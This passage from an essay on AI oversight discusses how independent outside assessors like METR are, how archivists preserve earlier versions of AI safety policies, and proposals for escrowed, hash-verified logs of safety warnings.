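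Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies and that it works in a building with some of those companies' employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. The point about access is stronger. Anthropic's chief executive has compared embedded assessors to bank supervisors, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. The point about personal ties is weaker because METR has disagreed with Anthropic on important questions in its reports.

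Even a fully independent assessor might not preserve much. OpenAI supplies Transluce's on-site devices and workspace, so most of the evidence will probably stay on site when the six weeks end. Transluce's published terms do not cover what it may keep. Some of OpenAI's older contracts released assessors from confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then an assessor may have no records left to consult.

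Outside assessors can also lose knowledge when staff leave. METR (2026) explains that details of unreleased models go only to the METR researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by code names. This is sensible security, but if those few people leave, METR could lose its knowledge of a company's old tests.

Outside copies should leave out material such as working attacks on a biology filter, because every copy is another target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys earlier in the year. That key gave access only to public models, but a stolen set of working attacks would be far worse.

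### People who save old versions

Companies have less control over archivists than over assessors, since archivists work from pages that are already public. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, runs AI Safety Watchtower, a website that logs announced and unannounced changes to their safety policies. In March 2025 the group noticed that Anthropic had removed from its website a list of voluntary commitments it had made to the Biden administration. Anthropic said it still held to them and would add a section to make that clear.

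Few people could have asked the question without a saved copy. But the copy showed only that the text was gone, and Anthropic had to explain why. An archivist can show a successor what a policy used to say, but can almost never explain why someone changed it.

Old versions can also reveal rules whose meaning is disputed. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined strong hacking ability with the ability to work alone for long periods. The Midas Project is an advocacy group, so its accusation deserves more caution than its copies of the text. Still, readers already disagreed about what one clause meant when the framework was less than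 a year old, and its main drafter, David Robinson, has since left OpenAI.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, publishes the companies' answers to its questionnaire. OpenAI's answers show which outside groups tested its o3 model and that these groups received early versions as well as the final candidates. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine saves copies of ordinary web pages, though it can miss short-lived versions and may remove pages at the owner's request. A copy can also survive by accident, as when a blogger quoted the first wording of OpenAI's 2025 account of GPT-2.

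### Depositing records before anyone needs them

Suppose the invented chatbot company fails in 2028, and another firm buys its model and filter but hires none of its staff. The buyer would learn from the system card that a biology filter exists, but the card probably wouldn't mention split requests or Warning 7.

Software suppliers often deposit their source code with an escrow agent, a neutral firm that gives the code to customers if the supplier goes bankrupt. The chatbot company could deposit its decision and warning records in the same way, encrypting them and updating them every month. The contract would specify who gets the records and when, for example a regulator and the new owner's head of safety if the company closes or sells the model. The company should pay the agent several years in advance, because it would stop paying if it went bankrupt. It should also get legal advice on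 whether the agreement would survive a bankruptcy.

The agent can't tell whether somebody altered a record before depositing it. A cryptographic hash helps with this. It is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one word, such as "overruled" to "resolved", produces a different hash. If the company publishes the hash of its warning log every month, anyone who later obtains that month's log can recalculate the hash and check that it matches. Publishing the hash does not reveal the log's contents. Checking it won't detect a warning that was never entered, so people who submit warnings should be able to confirm that theirs are in the log before the company publishes the hash.

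An embedded assessor could do a simpler check while the company is still running. On the first and last days, the assessor would ask for a list of every open or overruled warning, with its number, date and owner but none of the dangerous details. If a warning was on the first list but not the second, the assessor would ask to see the answer that closed it. The contract should let the assessor keep both lists and report publicly how many warnings had disappeared without an answer.
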